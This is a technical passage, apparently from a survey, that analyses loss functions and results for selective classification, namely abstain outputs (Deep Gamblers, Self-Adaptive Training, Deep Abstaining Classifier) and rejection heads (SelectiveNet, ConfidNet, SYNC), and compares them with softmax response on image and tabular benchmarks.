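At the start of training, a ten-class network can do little better than guess. Guessing gives a loss of log 10, or 2.30, per example. Putting all the probability on the abstain output gives a loss of log o, where o is the payoff, or 0.79 for a payoff of 2.2. The network can therefore reduce its loss quickly by abstaining on every example. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* calls this "trivial learning".

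The gradient shows how a network gets stuck there. Differentiating the gambler's loss shows that an example raises the abstain logit whenever the correct class's K-way probability is below 1/o:

q_y < 1/o.

With ten classes, q_y starts near 0.1, which is below 1/o for every permitted payoff. Almost every early example therefore makes abstaining more likely, which weakens the training signal for the classes. If p_r has reached 0.9 while q_y is still 0.1, the upward push on the correct class's logit is about 0.014 for a payoff of 2.2, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary softmax.

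*Deep Gamblers* found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with payoffs below 6.3 learned only to abstain. The remedy was to train them with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) before switching to the gambler's loss. This warm-up lasted 50 epochs for SVHN networks with payoffs below 6 and for every cats-and-dogs network. The best CIFAR-10 model had a payoff of 2.2, so its result depended on the warm-up.

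The tipping point can be very sharp. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* tested different payoffs on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with half of the training labels corrupted. Learning almost failed at a payoff of 8.20 and worked at 8.21. Above the tipping point, lower payoffs protected better against the wrong labels and raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so the most useful payoffs are close to the point where learning fails.

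In *Deep Gamblers*, a low payoff improved rejection but also made results vary more, and with a payoff close to 1 the network did not fit its training data well. With a high payoff, the abstain probabilities became so small that numerical error affected their ranking. The researchers tried payoffs in steps of 0.2 and chose among them with a validation set. The 2025 study also tunes the payoff on validation data.

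Results on two-class problems suggest that this tuning often goes wrong. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and divided each method's selective error by that of always guessing the most common class. On the two-class datasets at 70% coverage, the ratio was about 0.56 for Deep Gamblers, one of the two worst methods, and 0.36 for softmax response. At 99% coverage the ratios were 0.62 and 0.49, so the Deep Gamblers classifiers were worse even when they rejected very little. The benchmark does not isolate the cause, but with two classes the payoff must be between 1 and 2, which is a narrow range to tune within.

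The gradient separates examples with q_y below 1/o from the rest, so Pugnana and colleagues overstate the problem when they also object that a fixed payoff gives the method no explicit way to steer abstention towards difficult examples. But a fixed payoff can't move that threshold as the network improves.

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* proposes a payoff that does move, set separately for each example:

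o = 1 / Σₖ qₖ²

This is roughly the number of classes the network spreads its probability over. It is 10 when ten classes are equally likely, 1 when one class has all the probability, and about 2 for class probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At the start of training, q_y and 1/o are both about 0.1, so the loss no longer pushes every example towards abstention.

With half of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, a small network was 41.1% accurate with cross-entropy, 40.6% with a fixed payoff and 51.9% with a moving payoff. With 20% corrupted, the three accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. Even with the moving payoff, the CIFAR-10 runs began with ten epochs of cross-entropy.

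### Moving targets

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, give the abstain output a target of its own, built from the network's past predictions. The method stores a target t for every training example. At first t is simply the label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After each epoch, the method mixes in a little of the network's current prediction:

t ← αt + (1 − α)p

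Here α controls how slowly the target moves. The loss then splits each example between its labelled class and the abstain output:

−t_y log p_y − (1 − t_y) log p_r

When t_y is 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For any fixed target, the loss is smallest when p_y = t_y and p_r = 1 − t_y, so any probability taken from the labelled class goes to the abstain output.

In the selective-classification experiments, α was 0.99 and training lasted 300 epochs. If the network keeps giving an image's label a probability of about 0.3, t_y falls to 0.56 after 100 epochs and to 0.33 after 300, when two thirds of the target is on the abstain output. An image the network learns quickly keeps a target close to 1. As the target falls, the network also no longer has to memorize a label it can't predict any other way, which may be why the method improves accuracy.

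These experiments updated the targets from the first epoch, without a warm-up. The loss is still close to cross-entropy early on, because the targets start as plain labels and move by only 1% of the gap per epoch.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report an error of 6.05% at full coverage, 1.93% at 90% and 0.67% at 80%. *Deep Gamblers* had reported 6.12%, 2.19% and 0.66%, so the two methods have nearly the same error at full and 80% coverage. The largest improvement was on photographs of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, where the error was 0.15%, compared with 0.46% for Deep Gamblers. Deep Gamblers did slightly better on these photographs at full coverage.

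The moving targets also work without an abstain output. The network then trains on the whole target t, and examples with uncertain targets count for less. On ImageNet, this version raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.2% with the original labels and from 69.5% to 71.5% with 40% of the labels corrupted, so at least some of the method's accuracy gain doesn't require an extra class.

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, tested whether the abstain outputs themselves were useful. They trained networks with the Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training losses on 100 of ImageNet's classes. At full coverage, the error was 14.32% for an ordinary classifier, 13.49% for Deep Gamblers and 13.58% for Self-Adaptive Training. They then ignored the abstain output and applied softmax response to the original classes.

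Errors fell at every coverage below 100% when the abstain output was no longer used to choose which inputs to reject. At 80% coverage, the error fell from 5.21% to 4.52% for Deep Gamblers and from 5.20% to 4.46% for Self-Adaptive Training. An ordinary classifier with softmax response had an error of 4.99%, so at this coverage both methods did worse than it when they used their abstain outputs, even though their underlying classifiers were better. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern for a separate rejection head.

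CIFAR-10 is a partial exception. At 70% coverage, the Deep Gamblers abstain output had an error rate of 0.30%, compared with 0.43% for softmax response on the same network. The difference is about nine images out of 7,000, too few to weigh against the ImageNet results.

### Abstaining from wrong labels

The Deep Abstaining Classifier of Thulasidasan and colleagues was designed for training sets with many wrong labels. Its loss is

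(1 − p_r) × (−log q_y) − α log(1 − p_r),

where α is now the weight of the penalty for abstaining. The parts are the same two that make up joint cross-entropy, but with different weights.

Let g be the classification loss, −log q_y. The best abstain probability is zero if g is no more than α, and 1 − α/g otherwise. With α = 0.5, it is zero for an example with a classification loss of 0.41 and 0.79 for one with a loss of 2.41. If the network knew the true class probabilities, the average of g would be their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The ideal abstain output would then again be a function of the class probabilities.

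Real networks don't stay at this ideal, because a large network can memorize even random labels. As it memorizes, g falls below α on every example and the network stops abstaining. If α is very small, the network instead abstains on everything before it can learn. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that, with a fixed α, long enough training always ends in one of these two states, and their experiments showed the same tendency.

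They therefore adjust α during training. The network first trains without abstaining, for 20 of the 200 epochs in their main experiments, while the program keeps a running average of the classification loss. The program then sets α to 1/64 of that average, so the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, and raises α steadily over the remaining epochs. This keeps the network from abstaining on every example, but it doesn't keep the network from eventually memorizing the training data, so they also need a validation set to decide when to stop.

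In one experiment, researchers put a smudge on 10% of the training images in STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and gave those images random labels. The network learned to abstain on almost exactly the smudged images, including new ones. But when the researchers ranked test images by softmax probability, the network's risk-coverage curve was close to that of an ordinary network. The clear gain in accuracy came from removing the rejected images from the training set and training an ordinary network on the rest.

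In another experiment, they randomized the labels of all the monkey photographs. The abstaining network rejected about 80% of the monkeys in the test set, while an ordinary network gave many of them confident wrong labels. Because the monkeys' labels were random, softmax response would have rejected them too if the class probabilities had been accurate. The ordinary network's probabilities were inaccurate, and the abstain output gave a small but consistent advantage in selective error in this experiment.

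The accuracy figures for randomly scattered label errors also come from networks trained on a cleaned training set. The abstaining network identifies suspect examples, and a network with no reject option trains on the rest. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The "perfect cleaning" row is for a network trained after removing exactly the corrupted examples.

| Training method | 20% corrupted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
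|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 67.2 |
| Cleaning with the abstaining network | 92.9 | 90.7 | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| Perfect cleaning | 92.6 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| Moving targets, no abstain output | 94.1 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 78.6 |

Cleaning helped at every noise level and worked almost as well as perfect cleaning when fewer than half the labels were corrupted. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of labels corrupted, it removed 87% of the images, but a third of the remaining labels were wrong and accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.2%. The last row of the table comes from Huang and colleagues, who used the same type of network. Their moving targets gave higher accuracy than cleaning at all four noise levels, without an abstain output or a second round of training.

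## Training a separate head to decide which inputs to answer

A separate rejection head can also learn from ordinary labelled data, without any examples marked "reject". It learns which examples the classifier gets wrong or which are hard for it.

### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) passes each image through a shared body and then three heads. The prediction head is a K-way softmax. The selection head gives a score g between 0 and 1, where 1 means "answer". It has a hidden layer of 512 units, so it can learn a nonlinear boundary in feature space. The auxiliary head is another K-way softmax, used only during training.

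Let ℓᵢ be the prediction head's cross-entropy on example i and gᵢ the selection score. The selective loss is an average of the ℓᵢ weighted by the scores:

R = Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.4. If every score is 0.8, R is 0.8. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, the average score is still 0.8, but R falls to 0.4. The network has halved R by giving the hardest image less weight, without labelling any image better.

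Left alone, this loss would favour answering only the easiest image. SelectiveNet therefore has a target coverage T and a penalty for falling short of it. With G for the average score and A for the auxiliary head's ordinary cross-entropy, the full loss is

α × [R + λ × max(0, T − G)²] + (1 − α) × A.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32 in all their image experiments.

Differentiating the bracket shows which scores rise. When coverage is at or above the target, training raises an example's score if its loss is below R and lowers it otherwise. When coverage is below the target, the cut-off moves up to

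R + 2λG(T − G).

With a target of 80%, falling short by one percentage point raises the cut-off by about 0.5. The third image in the example above has a loss of 0.5, which is above R, so its score would start to fall, but the penalty would soon raise it again.

The scores also determine how much the prediction head learns from each image. Its gradient from image i is the ordinary gradient multiplied by gᵢ / Σ gᵢ, so an image with a score of zero contributes nothing. The hardest of the four images has a quarter of the total weight when all scores are equal, and a sixteenth after its score drops to 0.2.

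### Why there is an auxiliary head

Early in training, the network hasn't yet learned useful features, so its losses are a poor guide to which images are hard. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that without the auxiliary head, the network would focus on a fraction of the training set at this stage and overfit to the wrong images, while the shared layers would receive almost no training signal from the rest. The auxiliary head weights every image equally throughout training, so the shared features have to be useful for the rejected images too.

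The paper's argument is sound, but the one observation it offers as support counts against it. The paper reports that a very small α gives poor selective error, and a small α strengthens the auxiliary head and weakens the selective loss.

Even with the auxiliary head, SelectiveNet separates some images by class less well than others. A two-dimensional plot of the features of a network trained for 70% coverage shows the rejected CIFAR-10 images in a central cluster, with planes, ships and birds mixed together. In an ordinary network, the rejected images are still fairly well separated by class. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that SelectiveNet saves capacity by not separating images it won't answer. If so, its labels for those images would be worse when it had to answer them, and its known-class accuracy would fall.

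### What it did to error rates

The table gives selective error on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last two columns come from Feng and colleagues, who reimplemented SelectiveNet and trained five networks for each setting.

| Coverage | Softmax response (2019) | SelectiveNet (2019) | Softmax response (2023) | SelectiveNet (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.61 | 6.47 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.63 | 2.49 |
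| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

At 80% coverage, the 2019 difference between 0.86% and 1.05% is about 15 mistakes in 8,000 answers. The replication found a smaller advantage at 80% and 90% coverage, close to the variation between runs. On the cats and dogs photographs, the original gain at 80% coverage was larger, with an error of 0.35% against 0.68%. On the SVHN house numbers, there was no gain at 95% coverage.

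The 2019 full-coverage figures are identical for all methods on all three sets of photographs. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match to a hundredth of a point every time, so these figures almost certainly come from one ordinary network. They therefore don't show how SelectiveNet's training affects known-class accuracy.

Feng and colleagues found that the error at full coverage fell from 6.61% to 6.47% on CIFAR-10, which is within the noise, and from 14.32% to 13.77% on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. But they trained each network for the coverage at which they tested it, which here was 100%. With that target, training penalizes the selection head for every image it declines, so the prediction head learns from nearly all images. These results don't show the known-class accuracy of a network trained to decline a fifth of its inputs.

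SelectiveNet can also reject a disproportionate share of inputs from a rare class. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. The rarer class's share of SelectiveNet's answered inputs was 0.95 times its share of all inputs at a target coverage of 99%, and 0.38 times at 70%. Most of the 18 methods in the benchmark had this problem to some degree, but SelectiveNet was one of the two worst. A network usually has higher losses on a rare class, and the selective loss lowers the scores of examples with high losses.

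### One network for each coverage

Because SelectiveNet's loss includes the target coverage, a new network has to be trained for each target. Feng and colleagues needed 2.75 days on one graphics card to train a SelectiveNet on ImageNet100, so training for ten coverages takes about four weeks. A network with an abstain output took two days to train and could be used at all ten.

The coverage target used in training doesn't precisely determine coverage at test time. When Geifman and El-Yaniv let their CIFAR-10 networks answer whenever g exceeded 0.5, a target of 70% produced a test coverage of 77%, and a target of 95% produced 91%. They therefore set the threshold using held-out images, as one would for softmax response.

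With an adjustable threshold, one network trained for a middling coverage would have been enough on CIFAR-10. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained five networks for different coverages and tested each at five coverages. The network trained for 80% was about as good at every coverage as the network trained for that coverage, with an error of 0.34% at 70% coverage and 2.40% at 90%. The network trained for 90% did badly at 70%, with an error of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%, but it had the lowest error of the five at 80%.

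### Collapse at low coverage

CIFAR-10 is too easy for tests at low coverage, since a good network makes almost no mistakes on the 70% of images it is most confident about. Feng and colleagues used ImageNet100 to test coverages as low as 10%. The table shows selective error in percent.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Ordinary network with softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.77 |
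| 30% | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 48.87 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 99.00 | 0.20 |

Guessing among 100 equally common classes gives an error of 99%. Using softmax response to choose the images barely helped at 20% coverage and did not help at all at 10%, so the prediction head had failed as well as the selection head.

Feng and colleagues suspect that a low coverage target lets the network ignore most of its training images with little penalty. The loss function supports this. Suppose the prediction head always predicts the same one of the 100 classes, and the selection head accepts only images of that class. The selective loss is then zero and coverage is 1%. With λ = 32, the penalty for the missing coverage is 20 when the target is 80%, but 1.2 when it is 20% and 0.26 when it is 10%. A network that assigns equal probability to all 100 classes and accepts every image has a loss of log 100, or about 4.6.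 At a low target, an untrained network can therefore greatly reduce its loss by rejecting nearly every image.

This solution isn't the best one, because a network that labels the accepted images correctly and meets its target has no penalty, but it is hard for training to leave. An image with a selection score g near zero barely affects the prediction head's training, so its loss stays high, and the high loss keeps its score low. The selection head also learns slowly on such images, because the slope of the sigmoid is g(1 − g), or about 0.01 when g is 0.01. The auxiliary head keeps training the shared body, but it can't train the prediction head's weights.

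The example only partly explains the measured errors. At 10% coverage, a network stuck in that state would accept nine images of other classes for each one it recognised, giving an error of 90%, but the measured networks had even higher errors.

### Adding a head to a finished classifier

ConfidNet avoids these problems by leaving the classifier unchanged. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) first train an ordinary classifier and freeze it. They then attach five small layers to its last features and train these layers to predict p_y, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

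Softmax response can be high even when the label is wrong. The probability the model gives to the correct class separates right answers from wrong ones better. The answer is right if this probability is above one half, because no other class can be higher, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, because some other class must be higher. Only values between the two are ambiguous, and Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers there.

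At test time nobody knows the correct class, so the head has to estimate p_y from the features. It trains on the squared difference between its output and p_y, and the output that minimizes this is the expected value

Σₖ ηₖ(x) pₖ(x),

where ηₖ(x) is again the true probability of class k. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, this would be Σₖ pₖ², which anyone can compute from the softmax without a head. With two classes it would rank inputs exactly as softmax response does. ConfidNet can therefore improve on the class probabilities only where they are wrong in some way that the features reveal.

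After training the new layers, the method copies the classifier's body and adjusts the copy to predict confidence better. The original body still produces the labels. No weight that affects a label changes, so known-class accuracy stays the same, but the system has to run two bodies on each input. On CIFAR-100, adjusting the copy only slightly improved a measure of how well low confidence identifies errors, from 72.7% to 73.7%.

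*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, averages results over five runs. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 92.1% for ConfidNet and 91.2% for softmax response. The area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 1.27% with softmax response to 1.18% with ConfidNet on CIFAR-10, and from 11.3% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, the difference was within the noise.

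Both scores in these comparisons are tested on the same mistakes because the labels come from the same classifier. With a jointly trained head, the mistakes differ. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a method may raise AUROC while making the classifier worse, if the mistakes it adds are easy to detect. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve instead, because it counts the added mistakes.

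Their own comparison used this measure and included ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a jointly trained confidence branch. It covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Softmax response was the best method overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared ConfidNet and several other scores on six sets of medical images and found none that consistently beat softmax response. That study used the same regularization (measures against overfitting) for every method, because differences in regularization can be mistaken for differences between scores. ConfidNet's original gains are probably real for the small networks that produced them, but they haven't appeared reliably elsewhere.

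### Hints at a price

The confidence branch in that comparison comes from *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018). It uses the same features as the class output and trains alongside it. DeVries and Taylor compare the training to an exam in which students may take hints for a small penalty, so the number of hints a student takes shows how unsure the student was.

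The branch gives a confidence s between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a mixture of the network's own class probabilities and the correct answer, in which the correct class gets

s × p_y + (1 − s).

At s = 1 the network has no help, and at s = 0 it receives the whole answer. The full loss charges for that help:

−log(s p_y + 1 − s) − λ log s

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for a hint. The best confidence is 1 if p_y, the probability of the correct class, is at least 1/(1 + λ), and λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p_y)) otherwise. With λ = 0.5, the best confidence is 1 when p_y is 0.8 and 0.37 when p_y is 0.1.

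A hint also reduces what the classifier learns. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient at every class logit shrinks by the factor

s p_y / (s p_y + 1 − s).

At the best confidence for λ = 0.5, the first example trains the class predictions at full strength and the second at about 6% of full strength, so the network learns least from the examples it classifies worst. This can help when those examples are mislabeled, but it can also keep the network from learning a complicated boundary between classes.

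DeVries and Taylor found that giving hints during training acted as a very strong regularizer and reduced accuracy, so they gave hints for only half the examples in each batch. Confidence also tended to drift to 1 for every example. To prevent that, they adjusted λ after each step to hold the average of −log s near a fixed budget, usually 0.3.

With these corrections, the branch had little effect on known-class accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rose for all three types of network, from 4.17% to 4.39%, from 3.25% to 3.46% and from 5.28% to 5.44%. On SVHN, it fell for all three by about 0.1 percentage points. DeVries and Taylor conclude that the branch neither harms nor significantly improves the classifier, which is fair because the CIFAR-10 differences are about 20 images in 10,000.

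*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that the labels at test time come from the class output alone, without hints. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from what the classifier learned.

### How a head reaches the classifier

In joint training, the rejection head's gradient changes the shared layers. In SelectiveNet and the confidence branch, the head's output also changes how much each example counts in the class loss. For these two methods, blocking the head's gradient before it reaches the shared layers would not be enough to protect the classifier, because the examples would still have unequal weights.

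The size of the effect depends on the weights in the loss. In SelectiveNet, an α near 0 trains the shared body mostly through the auxiliary head, as in an ordinary classifier, while an α near 1 trains it mostly on the images the selection head accepts. In the confidence branch, a large penalty for hints keeps s close to 1 and the class loss close to ordinary cross-entropy.

The effect of a separate head also depends on how many mistakes the network still makes on its training data. Large networks often end training with almost none. SelectiveNet's scores rise or fall according to the difference between an example's loss and R, and when every loss is near zero, so is that difference. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, give this as the reason the selection head fails to recognise hard images and does badly at low coverage. Because the losses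 barely differ between examples, the head also has little influence left on the classifier.

Mishra and colleagues add a penalty during training for the squared difference between g and softmax response, and report lower selective error than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on three sets of photographs. Overfitting pushes softmax response towards 1 on the training images too, so the extra signal may be weak. They also allow softmax response to be raised to a power, which spreads out the values near 1. For example, a power of 10 turns 0.99 and 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.60. The penalty also pulls the network's top class probability towards g, so the head acts directly on the class logits, as an abstain output does.

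DeVries and Taylor found that when their network learned to label every training image correctly, the confidence branch began to give low confidence to easy images, so they made the training images harder by cropping, flipping and masking random patches. ConfidNet addresses the same problem through its target, p_y, the probability the classifier gives to the true class, which varies even among correctly labelled images. Replacing p_y with a right-or-wrong target lowered ConfidNet's score for finding errors on CIFAR-10 from 49.9% to 48.0%.

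Corbière and colleagues tried training the head on a held-out 10% of the data, since networks make more mistakes on images they weren't trained on. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was 96% accurate on its training images and 66% on held-out ones, the score for finding errors rose by only 0.2 points. On handwritten digits, where a small held-out set contains few mistakes, the score fell from 57% to 33% for one network.

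A larger held-out set leaves less data for training the classifier, so a separate head can lower accuracy even if it never changes the classifier's weights. The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues includes two methods from Franc and colleagues that train the classifier on half of the data and a separate uncertainty score on the other half. On datasets with more than two classes, at 99% coverage, their errors were about 0.25 and 0.26 times those of always guessing the most common class, compared with 0.20 for softmax response. Their classifiers were worse even with few inputs rejected, most likely because they were trained on half as many examples. At 70% coverage, the ratio had fallen to 0.13 for softmax response but was still 0.26 for one of the two methods.

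## Measured accuracy and rejection quality of the two designs on known classes

The papers that introduced SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training mostly report the combined effect of more accurate predictions and better choices about which inputs to reject. Feng and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing each method's own rejection score with softmax response.

### The same networks with a different score

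Their main test used ImageNet100, which has 5,000 test images, 50 from each class. They trained each method three times, and the table gives the averages in percent, with the variation between runs. The last two columns show selective error at 80% coverage.

| Training method | Known-class accuracy | Error, method's own score | Error, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.68 ± 0.14 | – | 4.99 ± 0.05 |
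| SelectiveNet | 86.23 ± 0.14 | 6.00 ± 0.22 | 4.47 ± 0.19 |
| Deep Gamblers | 86.51 ± 0.52 | 5.21 ± 0.32 | 4.52 ± 0.38 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 86.40 ± 0.30 | 5.20 ± 0.29 | 4.46 ± 0.13 |

All three methods raised known-class accuracy by 0.55 to 0.83 percentage points, or 28 to 42 images out of 5,000. These gains are small with only three runs per method, and the largest gain also has the largest variation. But there is no sign that either design made the classifier worse on these images.

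The fair baseline, which Feng and colleagues report only in their appendix, is the ordinary network using softmax response to decide which inputs to reject. SelectiveNet's head and the two abstain outputs all did worse than this baseline, but the same three networks beat it when they used softmax response instead.

The ordinary network mislabels about 716 of the 5,000 images. Rejecting the 1,000 images with the lowest softmax response removes 516 of those mistakes and leaves 200. The Self-Adaptive Training network makes 679 mistakes. Its abstain output removes 471 of them and leaves 208, so its poorer rejections outweigh its better labelling. On the same network, softmax response removes 501 mistakes and leaves 178. Softmax response also removes more mistakes than the abstain output on the Deep Gamblers network, 494 compared with 466.

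SelectiveNet's figures don't allow this calculation, because the results at 100% and 80% coverage come from networks trained for different targets. The network trained for 80% coverage left 240 mistakes when its head chose the images and 179 when softmax response did.

Net accuracy differs less. At 80% coverage, it was 76.0% for the ordinary network, 75.2% for SelectiveNet with its own head, and 76.4% for both SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training when they used softmax response.

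Feng and colleagues explain the weaker scores by noting that an abstain output or rejection head has its own weights, which may work less well on new images than on training images. The rejection score can then disagree with a classifier that is working properly. They show images that SelectiveNet's head accepted although the classifier was unsure and wrong, and others that it rejected although the classifier was confident and right.

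### Does the gain lie in the classifier?

Feng and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods succeeded because of better classifiers rather than their selection mechanisms. The results at 80% coverage support this, but those at lower coverages complicate it. The table gives selective error on ImageNet100 in percent, where "SR" means softmax response.

| Coverage | Ordinary, SR | Deep Gamblers, own | Deep Gamblers, SR | Self-Adaptive, own | Self-Adaptive, SR |
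|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.96 | 8.42 | 8.11 | 8.80 | 8.04 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

At 50% coverage and below, Deep Gamblers did worse than the ordinary network even with softmax response, although it labelled more images correctly overall. A more accurate classifier therefore doesn't necessarily rank its most confident answers better. The difference at 30% coverage is only about five mistakes in 1,500 answers, but Deep Gamblers did worse at all five coverages from 50% down.

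The experiments also do not establish why the classifiers improved. Feng and colleagues suggest that the architectural changes act as regularization. However, each method also changes the training loss, and the moving targets of Self-Adaptive Training improve accuracy on ImageNet without an abstain output.

The evidence against the learned scores is strongest on Food101, which has 25,250 test photographs of 101 dishes. Across five runs of Self-Adaptive Training, replacing the learned score with softmax response cut the error at 80% coverage from 7.99% to 6.57%, or about 290 mistakes, and runs varied by only about 0.1 points. On Stanford Cars, which has photographs of 196 car models, the error at 80% coverage fell from 26.86% to 26.39%, but runs differed by more than a point. The drop was larger at 50% coverage, from 11.59% to 10.25%. Two other types of network also did better on Stanford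 Cars with softmax response at every coverage below 100%.

The number of classes seems to affect the two designs differently. Feng and colleagues tested subsets of ImageNet with 25 to 175 classes at 70% coverage. The benefit of switching to softmax response grew with the number of classes for SelectiveNet but shrank for Self-Adaptive Training, where switching reduced the error from 1.79% to 1.18% with 25 classes and from 3.03% to 2.88% with 175.

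They also added a small penalty on the entropy of the class probabilities, which pushes the network towards confident predictions. With this penalty and softmax response, Self-Adaptive Training had an error of 3.90% at 80% coverage on ImageNet100, compared with 4.46% without the penalty. On Stanford Cars, the penalty reduced the error at full coverage from 37.7% to 32.5%, so a large part of its benefit there came from more accurate classification. On Food101, it made no difference to the error at 80% coverage.

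### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks, with 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, from fields such as finance and healthcare. They call methods with an abstain output "learn-to-abstain" and methods with a jointly trained selection head "learn-to-select". A third family, "score-based", computes confidence from a classifier's outputs or features and includes softmax response, ensembles and ConfidNet.

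For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 20 combinations of settings, trained a network with the best one, and set its threshold using held-out data. They tested seven coverages from 70% to 99%. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled the test set 100 times. This resampling doesn't measure how much the results would change if they retrained the networks.

An ensemble that averages the softmax response of ten networks performed best overall, followed by softmax response on a single ordinary network. On datasets with more than two classes, the ensemble's error at 99% coverage was 0.18 times that of always guessing the most common class, and at 70% coverage it was 0.12 times. The single network's ratios were 0.20 and 0.13. On two-class datasets, the ensemble and the single network performed almost equally well.

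Deep Gamblers both classified and rejected inputs poorly on the two-class datasets. Raising the rejection rate from 1% to 30% lowered its ratio by only about 0.05, compared with about 0.13 for softmax response.

Most of the other differences were too small to be sure of. The researchers ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Depending on the coverage and the type of task, the top group contained between 8 and 14 methods whose average ranks did not differ significantly. Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet and ConfidNet each ranked significantly below the leading methods at least once, while Self-Adaptive Training never did. The test does not show that the methods in the top group are equally good, and because it uses ranks, it ignores the size of the differences.

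These results are consistent with Feng and colleagues' conclusion that a learned rejection score offers no general advantage over softmax response. But they don't show that training with an abstain output or a selection head generally produces better classifiers. When both kinds of network used softmax response, ordinary networks did better on average. SelectiveNet trained with the entropy penalty did significantly worse at least once even with softmax response, so changing the score doesn't fix every classifier.

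The two studies may have reached different results because they used different data. The benchmark's datasets have at most about 300,000 examples, many are tabular, and many have only two classes. The accuracy gains on ImageNet100 may therefore be real but not extend to such tasks.

### What average error hides

A classifier can have a low selective error and still treat the classes very unevenly. On the seven two-class datasets with a rare class, 11 of the 18 methods had the same problem as SelectiveNet at 70% coverage. The rare class's share of the answered inputs was less than half its share of all inputs.

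Multiplying this ratio by the coverage gives the share of rare-class inputs that the system answered. This is about 26% for SelectiveNet (0.375 times 70%) and about 29% for Deep Gamblers. A user who knew only the 70% coverage could not tell that the system declined nearly three quarters of the rare cases.

The only two methods without this problem are designed to preserve how well the classifier ranks the rare class above the common one. They reject inputs whose rare-class score lies between two bounds, and the rare class kept roughly its normal share of the answers. Chow's rule would also produce some imbalance, because rare-class inputs are often harder to distinguish from the other class than common-class inputs are.

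Pugnana and colleagues also tested the image classifiers on pictures made of random pixels, all of which an ideal system would reject. The best method, an ensemble scored by the entropy of its predictions, still answered 22% of them on average. The next best, the ensemble with softmax response, answered 35%, so every method with an abstain output or a selection head answered more than a third. Results depended heavily on the dataset. Most methods trained on SVHN house numbers rejected nearly all the noise when the target coverage was 90% or less, while most of those trained on a set of tissue images accepted nearly all of it at every coverage. None of these methods was trained on examples from outside the known classes.

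Thresholds in the benchmark were also set to meet target error rates, using Geifman and El-Yaniv's search method. With a strict target of one tenth of the error from always guessing the most common class, the ensemble with softmax response answered about 48% of inputs, and its average error was about a third of the target. SelectiveNet with the entropy penalty and softmax response had an average error 1.84 times the target.

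### A selection head that follows softmax response

Mishra and colleagues responded to these findings with SYNC, which trains SelectiveNet's head to follow softmax response. The table gives each network's selective error on ImageNet100, in percent, under both scores.

| Coverage | SYNC, own head | SYNC, softmax response | SelectiveNet, own head | SelectiveNet, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
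| 100% | 20.19 | 20.19 | 21.07 | 21.07 |
| 80% | 10.61 | 11.41 | 11.42 | 11.25 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 5.60 | 5.51 | 4.51 |
| 20% | 1.27 | 2.33 | 4.37 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

At 80% and 50% coverage, SYNC's head had a lower error than SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers with either score. Its margin over SelectiveNet with softmax response was about as large as the variation between runs at 80%, but clearly larger at 50%. At 20% and 10%, SelectiveNet with softmax response had a lower error than SYNC's head.

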